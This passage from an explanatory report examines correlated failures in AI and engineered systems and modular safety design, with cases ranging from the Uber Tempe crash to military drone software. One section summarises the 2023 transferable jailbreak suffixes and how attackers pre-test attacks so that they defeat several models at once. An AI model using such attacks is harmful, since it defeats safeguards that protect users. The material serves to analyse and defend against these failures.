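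Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time on ten-option questions would give the same answer on 81.1% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, $\kappa$ is about 0.47, where zero means no more agreement than chance. The full version of $\kappa$ also accounts for how confident each model is in each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models had higher $\kappa$.

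In the same study, models also graded one another's written answers. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. A reviewing agent built on a different company's model may therefore be less independent than it looks. The evidence for the trend comes from multiple-choice tests and models that are now old, and it does not establish what causes the similarity.

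Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested whether models make the same mistakes even after correcting for tempting wrong options. For each pair among 38 models, they took the cases where at least one was wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They calculated the chance level from the two models' error rates and how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. Agreement was above chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the least alike. They judged likeness by whether one model's text helps a file-compression program shrink the other's. Differences in meaning between the texts did not predict this agreement by themselves. The link with compression is fairly weak (a rank correlation of about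 −0.2), but it appeared on all ten sets of questions and could help designers choose between models that they can only observe from outside.

Measured correlations between the errors of particular pairs of models vary widely. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports 0.12 for the same pair on 62 other tasks, although several other models had correlations of around 0.9 with one another. With only 62 tasks, the true value for Claude and Gemini could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.36. Forecasting also exaggerates shared error, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, although correlations among human forecasters are usually only 0.1 to 0.3. Two models that fail independently on one job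 may fail together on another, so a designer has to measure how often they fail together on the job the system will do.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a direct test of Eckhardt and Lee's explanation. Teams of 30 agents running small models estimated unfamiliar quantities, and the researchers combined each team's answers. On any one question, the agents' deviations from their usual answer were practically uncorrelated, as the theory assumes, but the usual answer was wrong. Combining the answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, whereas independent and unbiased answers would have reduced it by 74% to 79%.

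### Questions that every model gets wrong

Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often a whole group fails on the same question. When every model fails, no vote among their answers can be right. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted only about 2%.

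Chen's explanation is equivalent to the beta-factor model. Every AI model gets some questions wrong, and on the rest the models fail independently. Adding models removes the joint failures that happen by chance, but not those on the questions every model gets wrong. Only 17 problems were of this kind, so their true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a mistake in the official answers would also make every model look wrong.

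Multiple-choice tests can hide these failures. At least one model correctly answered each of 130 multiple-choice science questions. When Chen asked 79 of those questions without the options, all the models missed the same 10. When dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will nearly always pick the right answer by luck. Most of the measurements above come from multiple-choice tests, but a model that describes images from a drone's camera has no options to choose from.

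### Attacks that work on several models

An attacker can deliberately look for weaknesses that models share. Researchers have known since 2013 that a small change to a picture, designed to fool one image classifier, often fools others with a different structure or different training data. The models have learned to rely on similar patterns, so disturbing those patterns can mislead all of them. An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle from a drone can therefore practise on a public model instead of a copy of the drone's, though the result may not work on the drone.

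An attack developed on one language model can also work on others. In 2023 a team led by Andy Zou used openly available models to find strings of apparent nonsense that made those models answer harmful requests. Many of the strings also worked on commercial models that the team could not inspect. They often worked on GPT-3.5 but very rarely on Claude 2, so transfer depends a great deal on the target. Those models are long out of date, and the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones.

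Multiplying the failure rates of two models in separate partitions can badly underestimate the chance that both fail. If each model has a 10% chance of falling for a randomly chosen attack, and their failures are independent, there is a 1% chance that both do. But an attacker who tests each attempt on two similar public models will send only those that fool both, so the chance that both models in the system fail can be much higher than 1%.

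### One faulty file

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations.

Falcon looks for signs of attack, and CrowdStrike frequently sends it small files that describe new threats. A rule in one of these files needed 21 inputs, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing input from memory outside the list of inputs. Part of Falcon runs inside the Windows kernel, so the error crashed the whole machine, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this didn't fix most of the computers that had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by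 hand.

In the CrowdStrike outage, each computer downloaded the file directly from CrowdStrike, whereas NotPetya had spread from machine to machine. Firewalls between the computers therefore made no difference. Macs and Linux computers with Falcon were unaffected because the file was only for Windows. Windows computers that were switched off during those 78 minutes were also unaffected.

The second group of survivors suggests an easy way to add diversity, which is to update machines at different times. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the machines and waited, it would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company introduced staged releases of these files afterwards. With security software, staging delays protection against new attacks for the machines updated last. It also catches only faults that show up quickly, so it will miss a bug that appears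 on a certain date or a weakness that an attacker is saving for later.

The same precaution applies to AI models. When a company replaces the model behind its service, every agent that calls the service may change its behaviour on the same day. A fleet of drones or drone boats with identical software faces the same risk.

### The price of diversity

In 2003, seven security specialists, including Dan Geer, published a report arguing that Microsoft's dominance had created a software monoculture, in which one attack could disable most of the world's computers. Whether using more varied software helps depends on what the attacker needs to succeed.

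Suppose a fleet runs on one software platform, which has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that an attacker finds this year. Now suppose the fleet is instead split evenly between two platforms, each with an independent 5% chance of containing such a flaw.

| Outcome | One platform | Two platforms |
|---|---|---|
| At least half of the fleet compromised | 5% | 9.75% |
| Whole fleet compromised | 5% | 0.25% |

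The second platform is well worth adding if the mission can go on with half the drones, but it nearly doubles the risk if every drone carries the same secret mission plan and the attacker only wants to read it. The 0.25% is also optimistic. If a fifth of the flaws are common to both platforms, the beta-factor formula gives about 1.2% instead.

Upkeep further weakens the case for two platforms, because each needs its own updates, tests and trained staff. An operator with the resources to maintain only one properly may end up maintaining both poorly, and then the 5% figure is too low for both.

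Diversity can also mean using weaker parts. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and two others 70%, with independent errors. A majority vote among them is right only 89% of the time, because the weaker two sometimes outvote the best. The same thing happens with real models. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best model alone was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote doesn't identify which model is right. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

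Chen found that a vote among three models of unequal quality did worse on average than the best of the three. With models of similar quality, a mixed group beat repeated answers from the best model by about 2.7 percentage points. That is a small gain for the cost of using several suppliers, but it could be worthwhile where mistakes are very expensive.

The fact that two models come from different companies is poor evidence that they will fail differently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that suppliers train on overlapping public text, adapt or copy from common base models, and tune their products to the same tests. It recommends measuring the correlation of errors directly, and again after each update. Littlewood and Miller's formula supports going further and pairing a model with something that isn't a language model, such as a laser rangefinder to check the height of a radio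 mast.

When two methods disagree, a system can switch to a safe state instead of using a third method to decide between them. Knight and Leveson describe railway signals in Sweden that turned red whenever two separately written programs gave different results. The Airbus A310 had two programs for its wing flaps and slats, and disconnected the system if their results differed by too much, since the crew could land without it. This approach protects against every failure except one in which both programs make the same error, but it requires a safe state. A drone that circles whenever its camera and rangefinder disagree is safe only until its battery runs low, and an enemy who can blind one sensor can keep it circling.

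## Accidents in which every part works as specified

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed in December 1999, most likely without any part failing. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) explains that the landing legs gave a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as such legs normally do. The software engineers had been told that this signal meant a landing, so their program shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air.

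Few of the usual protections would have helped. A partition or firewall would have passed the signal, because the software needed it to detect a landing. A second set of identical legs would have given the same false signal. Testing the legs and the software separately would have found nothing wrong, since each met its specification.

Engineers can rarely test every combination of modules. Ten modules can form 1,013 groups of two or more, including 45 pairs, and each group can be in many different states. Clear interfaces reduce the work because modules that cannot affect each other don't need to be tested together. But modules can also affect each other through the physical world, which a diagram of interfaces may not show.

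### Whether such accidents are inevitable

Perrow argued that complex, tightly coupled systems will have some accidents whatever their operators do. He developed this theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a small fault and the operators' misunderstanding of the plant's condition quickly led to a crisis. He also argued that extra safety devices may not help, because they add parts that can interact in new ways.

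Perrow's evidence consists of accident histories and a chart that plots whole industries by complexity and coupling. The chart is the weaker evidence because he acknowledged that he might have placed some industries according to how many accidents he knew they had, which would make the argument circular.

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with accident records. The chart places aircraft and nuclear weapons among complex, tightly coupled systems, yet airliners rarely crash, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Mining is fairly low on the chart but has always been dangerous. They also classify chemical plants as manufacturing and count them as evidence against Perrow, although he used a chemical plant as an example of a complex system. The nuclear weapons record is also doubtful evidence, because the political scientist Scott Sagan documented many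 near misses, and luck may partly explain the absence of accidental detonations.

In the 1980s another group of researchers, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that did dangerous work with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. *Organizing for Reliability*, a book from this high-reliability school, describes them as complex systems that worked under time pressure and were at best "nearly error free". The researchers credited expertise, close attention to small problems, duplicated checks and the freedom of front-line staff to act. For example, even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing.

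The school studied only organisations with good records, so it would have missed any that had the same habits and many accidents. Its evidence therefore cannot show that these habits caused the good records. Leveson and colleagues add that the conditions were unusually favourable. The technology changed slowly, the staff understood it almost completely, and in peacetime the Navy could cancel flights in bad weather. Most AI developers lack the first two advantages, because they replace models within months and cannot fully explain how they work.

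Air traffic control is also a poor counterexample to Perrow, because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, restricted how controllers hand aircraft between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. This is some of the best evidence for modular design in the debate, but the design depends on generous spacing, which limits how many aircraft can fly.

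Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a problem of control. Designers state a constraint on the whole system, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. They then decide which part must enforce it, what commands that part can give and what feedback it needs. Every controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the situation, and accidents often happen when that model is wrong. Reliability, the chance that a part meets its specification, is different from safety, since a chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while poisoning its neighbours.

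This view rests on accident investigations and on trials of an analysis method called STAMP. In a model of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, for example, trying to speed up the work shortened the schedule by less than 2% but made the design much less safe. Such trials suggest that the method finds real problems, but they don't compare accident rates with and without it. A missing constraint is also much easier to identify after an accident than before.

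Perrow's claim about whole industries is therefore poorly supported, since two designs in the same industry can differ greatly in coupling. His claim about individual designs is better supported. Leveson and colleagues agree with him that the more ways a design's parts can interact, the more dangerous combinations its designers will miss.

### Trained modules that adapt to one another's errors

Trained components make these combinations harder to foresee. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google point out that developers use machine learning precisely where they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary code. As a result, changing one input to a model may change how it uses all the others, which they summarise as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

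Improving one module can make the whole system less safe. Suppose a drone's vision software reports every distance 10% too short, and the planner, trained on those reports, has learned to divide them by 0.9. Engineers then correct the vision software. It scores better on its own tests and its messages keep the same format, but the planner still divides by 0.9, so it treats a mast 100 metres away as if it were 111 metres away.

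A majority vote among models can also become less accurate when one of them improves. Suppose three models answer 100 questions and each is wrong on three that the other two get right, so the majority is always right. A new version of one model is wrong on only one question, but one of the other models gives the same wrong answer to that question. The new version answers 99 questions correctly instead of 97, while the majority vote drops from 100 to 99.

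Sculley and colleagues warn that other teams may start to use a model's output without telling its owners, who then can't know what an update will affect. Two systems can also influence each other without being connected, as when the trading programs of two investment companies react to each other's effect on prices. As a precaution, engineers can keep a frozen copy of the old output until they have tested the new one with everything downstream, but the copy can go out of date and someone has to maintain both versions. The paper draws on experience at Google and does not measure how often improvements do harm.

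Later work supports parts of the argument. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025), a study of open-source projects that reuse pre-trained models, reports that minor changes in one model's output can silently break components that depend on it. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) examines cases where one company trains a model to meet a constraint, such as fairness, and another company trains it further. The constraint still limits the adapted model's performance, but that model may no longer meet it, so testing the original model can't replace testing the adapted one.

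Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, measured the effect of repairing one module in a chain. Their customer-service agent had four language-model modules: one rewrote the customer's request, the next made a plan, a router chose a tool, and the last wrote the reply. A separate model scored each module's mistakes, and the researchers combined the scores into a failure index (lower is better). One module at a time, they replaced the output with a stronger model's and reran the later modules. Replacing the router's output helped most, so they identified the router as the main cause of failure.

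The researchers then added five examples of corrected mistakes to the instructions of one module at a time and tested the agent on 111 new tasks.

| Model running the agent | Change in failure index with examples in the router | Change with examples in the request rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

For scale, the index averaged 1.87 when the agent chose the right first action and 4.69 when it did not. The examples in the router made two of the three agents worse. The rewriter's improvements were not statistically significant on their own, but the difference between the two repairs was significant for GPT-4o mini and Qwen.

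Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. But when they replaced the router's output with the stronger model's choices, the index fell by about 2.0 for GPT-4o mini and 1.8 for Llama, so the later modules worked very well with correct input. A simpler explanation is that the five examples led the router to choose worse tools. For Qwen, the examples even came from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. The experiment shows that trying to repair the weakest module can harm the whole system, but it is weak evidence that better output from one module harms the next.

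### The Uber test vehicle in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

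Uber's software detected objects with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each object and predicted its path from the label and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions. It could not calculate speed from a single position, so it often treated a newly labelled object as stationary. The woman was walking across the road towards the car's lane throughout the following sequence.

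| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
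| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system never labelled her as a pedestrian. It also wasn't designed to predict that pedestrians would cross the road away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect this.

The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop. At its travelling speed, it covered that distance in 2.1 seconds. A correct prediction as late as 2.6 seconds before impact would therefore have been early enough, but the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

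Uber's design then suppressed braking for one second, because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert her. After that second, braking within Uber's limits could no longer prevent the crash. In that situation the system was designed only to give an alert and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to soften the impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

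Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of the woman's movement. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scene on a track with the same model of car, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

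According to the NTSB, the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds before impact. The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators. A few months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The braking delay was defensible only if the operator was watching the road, and her inattention was so dangerous because the car had no other emergency braking left.

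The Tempe crash is a less clear example than the Mars lander, because the labels were wrong. But developers expect an experimental classifier to make mistakes, and each time a label changed, Uber's software dropped the object's earlier positions and so lost information about its movement. Several of the company's later fixes changed how the parts worked together. The revised software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, Uber removed the braking delay, and the two companies agreed which braking command had priority. In Uber's simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact, but the engineers already knew which accident they had to prevent.

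### Driving systems trained as a whole

Developers can avoid hand-written rules between modules by training one system to turn camera images into a driving plan, an approach called *end-to-end* driving. Such a system needs no rule that discards an object's earlier positions when its label changes. But it may have no list of labelled objects for an investigator to read, and without one the NTSB could not have reconstructed the crash in this detail.

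Some systems combine the two approaches. UniAD, which a Chinese research team published in 2023, keeps separate modules for tracking, prediction and planning but trains them together to improve the final plan. In tests on recorded drives, its planned paths were closer to the human driver's and led to fewer collisions than those of earlier systems.

In 2024 Zhiqi Li and colleagues found that these measures were a poor guide. A simple model that used no camera images, and little more than the car's own speed and motion, scored about as well as much more elaborate systems. Most of the recorded driving was easy, so continuing as before was usually right. Other road users in a recording also can't react to the car's choices. Both results are old for this field, but the problem applies to any comparison based on recordings. To learn which design is safer, researchers would have to let both drive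 in the same changing traffic, real or simulated, and count the collisions.

### Contracts between modules

Engineers can look for dangerous combinations before a system runs by writing a *contract* for each module. A contract states what the module assumes about its inputs and surroundings, $A$, and what it guarantees in return, $G$. If module 1 supplies module 2, the engineers check that

$$G_1 \Rightarrow A_2,$$

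which means that whenever module 1 keeps its guarantee, module 2's assumption is true.

The Mars lander's legs were guaranteed to produce a signal when it landed, but its software treated any signal as a landing. A reviewer with both of these statements in writing could have noticed, without testing anything, that the second does not follow from the first. In Tempe, the path predictor worked properly only if an object kept the same label, but the classifier gave the best label at each moment, so the label could change.

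Contracts can also reduce retesting. Schuler and colleagues propose that after replacing a trained module, engineers should need to recheck only that module and the contracts around it. Their contracts could include statistical promises, such as how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. They haven't tested this experimentally. Biggar and colleagues have a proof for their decision graphs, but it covers only controllers that choose actions from the current input, so it doesn't apply to a tracker that needs an object's earlier positions.

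The larger difficulty is that some assumptions cannot be written down. A vision module should be guaranteed to detect every pedestrian, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why developers train a model to detect them. A statistical guarantee is easier to state, but a module with 99% accuracy can still fail whenever the sun is low, and the figure applies only to conditions like those in the test.

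A contract covers only the assumptions that somebody thought of, and it may include some that no program can enforce. Uber's design relied on an operator to notice an emergency and brake. The company could have put that in a contract, but it would still have needed a way to keep the operator's attention on the road.

### A simple controller that takes over

A run-time monitor can catch some of what the contracts miss. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks many times a second whether a simple, trusted controller could still keep the machine safe if it took over now. The monitor switches to the simple controller just before a safe takeover would become impossible.

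For a car approaching an obstacle, the simple controller might only brake. If $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $v$ the speed, $t$ the delay before the brakes work and $a$ the deceleration, the car can still stop as long as

$$d > vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 metres a second, with a half-second delay and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, the monitor has to act at about 39 metres. Engineers can verify this rule even if they cannot verify the neural network that normally drives. The geo-fence on the Unmanned Little Bird worked similarly.

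The rule depends on an accurate value of $d$. A monitor in Tempe that relied on Uber's predictions would have detected no obstacle in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact, when the car was about 30 metres away and could no longer stop in time. Volvo's system used its own radar and camera, so a wrong label in Uber's software would not have affected it. Even separate sensors can share a weakness, such as poor vision in the dark.

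Suppose the main controller makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one error in a hundred. If the misses are independent, an accident happens about once in 100,000 hours, but if 30% of the errors come from a sensor that also misleads the monitor, it happens about once in 3,300 hours.

Designers also have to limit false alarms. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so even one false alarm per million checks would cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 28 hours. Uber used its one-second delay to address this problem. The company reported no increase in false alarms after removing the delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

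The simple controller needs a safe action as well. Aborting a landing on an aircraft carrier is almost always safe because there is usually little other traffic. But Leveson and colleagues report that at busy airports, pilots who aborted a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Each pilot made a sensible decision, and only changing the airport's procedures or runways could remove the conflict. Drones that fly close together have the same problem. If each drone's monitor makes it climb to avoid an obstacle, two may collide, so the designers have to plan emergency manoeuvres for the whole group.

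## Modular AI in weapons and military platforms

The US Air Force is buying jet drones in which one company's program decides what to do and another company's program keeps the aircraft flying. This resembles pairing a complex controller with a simpler trusted one. But the Air Force chose the division mainly so that it could update the first program often and change its supplier. The division may also contain faults or intrusions, but engineers have to check that separately.

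### What the law asks for

A fighter may stay in service for decades, and if only its maker knows how the radar connects to the computers, the maker can set the price of every upgrade. Congress therefore requires major weapons programmes that receive approval for early or full development after 1 January 2019 to use a *modular open system approach* "to the maximum extent practicable" (10 U.S.C. § 4401). The stated purposes are incremental development, competition, innovation and interoperability.

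The law's definition requires "severable" components that the military can add, remove or replace during a weapon's life, connected through interfaces that follow widely supported standards. It lists the benefits as lower costs, shorter schedules, technical upgrades and interoperability, plus a catch-all for others, but does not mention stopping a fault or an intruder from spreading.

A part can be replaceable without being isolated. A lamp with a standard plug fits any socket in the house, but the wiring and fuses, not the plug, determine whether a short circuit in the lamp cuts power to the whole room. A program can also be isolated in its own partition and still be replaceable only by its maker.

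The Air Force's vocabulary reflects the first aim. Open Mission Systems, an older standard for the electronics and software that carry out an aircraft's mission, calls its modules "Units of Replaceability", according to Open Arsenal's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*. According to AFRL's *OAM Brochure*, a supplier only has to document its module's external interfaces and the resources the module needs. The standard offers "Plug and Talk" but does not guarantee "Plug and Play", so even replacement is not automatic. The declared interfaces would help an engineer write firewall rules, but declaring them doesn't stop a module from using a connection its supplier left out.

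Replaceability can even help an attacker, because an interface that accepts any compliant supplier's module will also accept a malicious one unless it checks the sender's identity. In *An Architectural Perspective on Securing Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems*, McClurg and Vriesenga describe a rogue device on a vehicle's shared data line that takes control of the brakes by answering before the real AI component does. They propose that the devices at both ends of every connection authenticate each other. The two engineers, who work for the weapons maker BAE Systems, say that most connections between components in modern systems are unsecured trust relationships, but they offer this as a professional judgement, without measurements.

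A standard can also make containment easier. The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), a set of message definitions for military missions, lets each programme adopt only the messages it needs, according to Open Arsenal's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*. A drone's flight software could then reject any message that isn't on a short list. An enemy can learn what valid messages look like from the published definitions, but a design that depended on keeping them secret would fail as soon as one aircraft was captured.

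### Two programs in one aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft are new drones that fly alongside crewed fighters and take orders from their pilots. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered the first production aircraft, the FQ-42A from General Atomics and the FQ-44A from Anduril, and expected to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). By September the plan had grown to at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*, 2026).

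The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a standard that the government owns, divides each drone's software in two.

| | Mission autonomy | Flight autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Turns a pilot's orders into tactics and manoeuvres | Keeps the aircraft flying safely |
| Supplier | A software company chosen separately | The aircraft's maker |
| Planned pace of change | Frequent, perhaps daily | Much slower, because changes affect flight safety |

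If a fighter pilot orders a drone to patrol an area, the drone's mission program plans a path and sends it to the flight program, which follows it by operating the engine and control surfaces. Data on the aircraft's position and performance must also flow back to the mission program. The aircraft maker connects the two programs, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*.

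A well-built boundary here could keep the drone flying if the mission program crashed, and could block a turn that would break the wings. It can't check whether a valid order makes military sense, just as the partitions on the Unmanned Little Bird could not block a false point sent by the camera software.

It is less clear how firmly the two programs are isolated on these aircraft. The Department of the Air Force's briefing *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) claims "strong isolation" between flight-critical and mission-critical components for a companion standard, the Agile Mission Suite. For A-GRA, it claims only that new software will have a minimal effect on airworthiness, an aircraft's fitness to fly safely. The Air Force published both standards in July 2026. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures*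 says that together they allow updates to mission software "without impacting airworthiness".

A standard interface alone is not enough to support that claim. If the two programs share a processor, they need the kind of partition that seL4 provides, and if they share a data line, one must not be able to block the other by flooding it. The programs can also affect each other through the aircraft. A new mission program that makes the aircraft turn harder and accelerate more often will burn more fuel, even if every command is within the permitted limits.

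### What the test flights showed

General Atomics' prototype first flew in August 2025 and Anduril's in October, according to AVweb's *Air Force Awards Uncrewed Fighter Contracts*. In February 2026 the General Atomics aircraft flew with mission software from Collins Aerospace, connected through A-GRA. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)* says the aircraft carried out commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours.

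On 24 February, Anduril's drone went further and switched mission programs in the air. According to the company's account, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, the aircraft took off and flew to a set point, where Shield AI's Hivemind took over and ran a series of tests. Anduril's own program, Lattice, then repeated the tests, and the drone returned to land. The flight is good evidence that one mission program can replace another. It also shows that the aircraft could fly for a while without Hivemind, so the two were loosely coupled, at least in a planned test.

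Some claims about exchangeability go beyond what the flights have shown. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* says two competing mission programs have each flown both companies' aircraft, but it also quotes a Shield AI employee who says Hivemind flew General Atomics' drone only in simulation. He also says connecting the software to a new aircraft takes weeks, whereas Open Arsenal says programs can move between aircraft in hours. Both could be true if the shorter time applies only after engineers have done the integration once.

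These flights tested whether the programs could work together. A test of containment would put a crashing or hostile mission program on board and measure what it could do to the flight program, as the red team did from the Little Bird's camera partition. Until someone reports such a test on these drones, the claim that their design isolates the two programs is unverified.

On 6 April 2026 a General Atomics drone crashed shortly after take-off. The company's safety review attributed the crash to an autopilot miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026). The autopilot is part of the flight autonomy, which is separate from the mission software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The fault was therefore in the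 system that has to keep the aircraft safe when the mission software fails, and no barrier between the two would have helped.

A simple controller can protect a machine from a complex controller only if the simple one is more trustworthy. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) describes this autopilot as a newly designed, high-performance system, so it had little record to justify that trust. The pause in flight tests, which lasted until 21 May, applied to General Atomics' prototype. The programme also had a second aircraft design from another company, which gave it protection that the software interface could not.

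### A learned pilot with a person on board

Earlier tests had put a trained neural network at the controls of a full-size fighter, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. The aircraft made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023 under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. In practice dogfights, the X-62A and a crewed F-16 came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles an hour. The neural network had to follow the same safety rules as human pilots.

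The X-62A also carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI, as Strauss (2024) describes in *Up to Speed*. DARPA reported that the pilots never had to do so during the dogfights, which is encouraging evidence about the learned pilot but little evidence about the safeguard. Engineers had also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme before this result, and a fixed, carefully verified safety layer is supposed to make that pace of change unnecessary.

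Uncrewed aircraft need an automatic replacement for the safety pilot. The U.S. Air Force flew AI agents on an uncrewed jet, the XQ-58A, and said the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework" (*AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft*). Later XQ-58A tests began with navigation and safety checks before moving to one-against-one interceptions (Aerospace America, *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*). Starting with easy tasks is sensible, but it means the safety layers get the hardest inputs last.

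### What the official reviews measured

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon's own cybersecurity tests in its 2018 report *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity*. Between 2012 and 2017, testers found mission-critical weaknesses in nearly every weapon under development that they examined. In one case, two people gained access to a weapon within an hour and full control within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds.

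Detection was also poor. One weapon's intrusion alarm worked correctly, but its users ignored it because it was always red. GAO warned that the known weaknesses were probably a fraction of the total, since testers had limited time and access. It also noted that attacks on outside systems a weapon relies on can make the weapon less effective.

These findings are old, and programmes have changed since. GAO's 2021 follow-up found that the Pentagon had done more testing and improved its guidance, but three of the five contracts GAO examined had no cybersecurity requirements when they were awarded. A supplier can fulfil such a contract with a module that has a standard interface but no security barrier behind it.

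In January 2025 GAO reviewed modular design in 20 weapon programmes. Fourteen reported using a modular open approach to at least some extent, while others cited the added cost and time of the design work. Most programmes had not covered all the key planning elements in their documents. GAO noted that modular designs may need extra planning for cybersecurity, but it assessed how well programmes had planned for competition and replacement.

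In *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems for the Department of the Air Force* (2023), the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for developing, testing and maintaining AI systems. They recommended red teams that would attack the AI as an enemy might.

None of these reviews measured how well the systems contained damage. The cybersecurity tests showed whether intruders got in and took control, but did not compare the damage in systems with and without internal boundaries. In a useful test, testers would give a red team control of one module and count the functions it could reach from there, then repeat the exercise after each major update.

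### Modules in separate bodies

The most thorough way to separate modules is to put them in different machines. From 2007, DARPA's System F6 programme tried to do this by dividing the functions of a large satellite among several small ones, which would fly near each other and share those functions by radio. One might carry the sensor, another a powerful computer and a third the link to the ground. If a launch failed or a computer became obsolete, operators would replace only the affected satellite.

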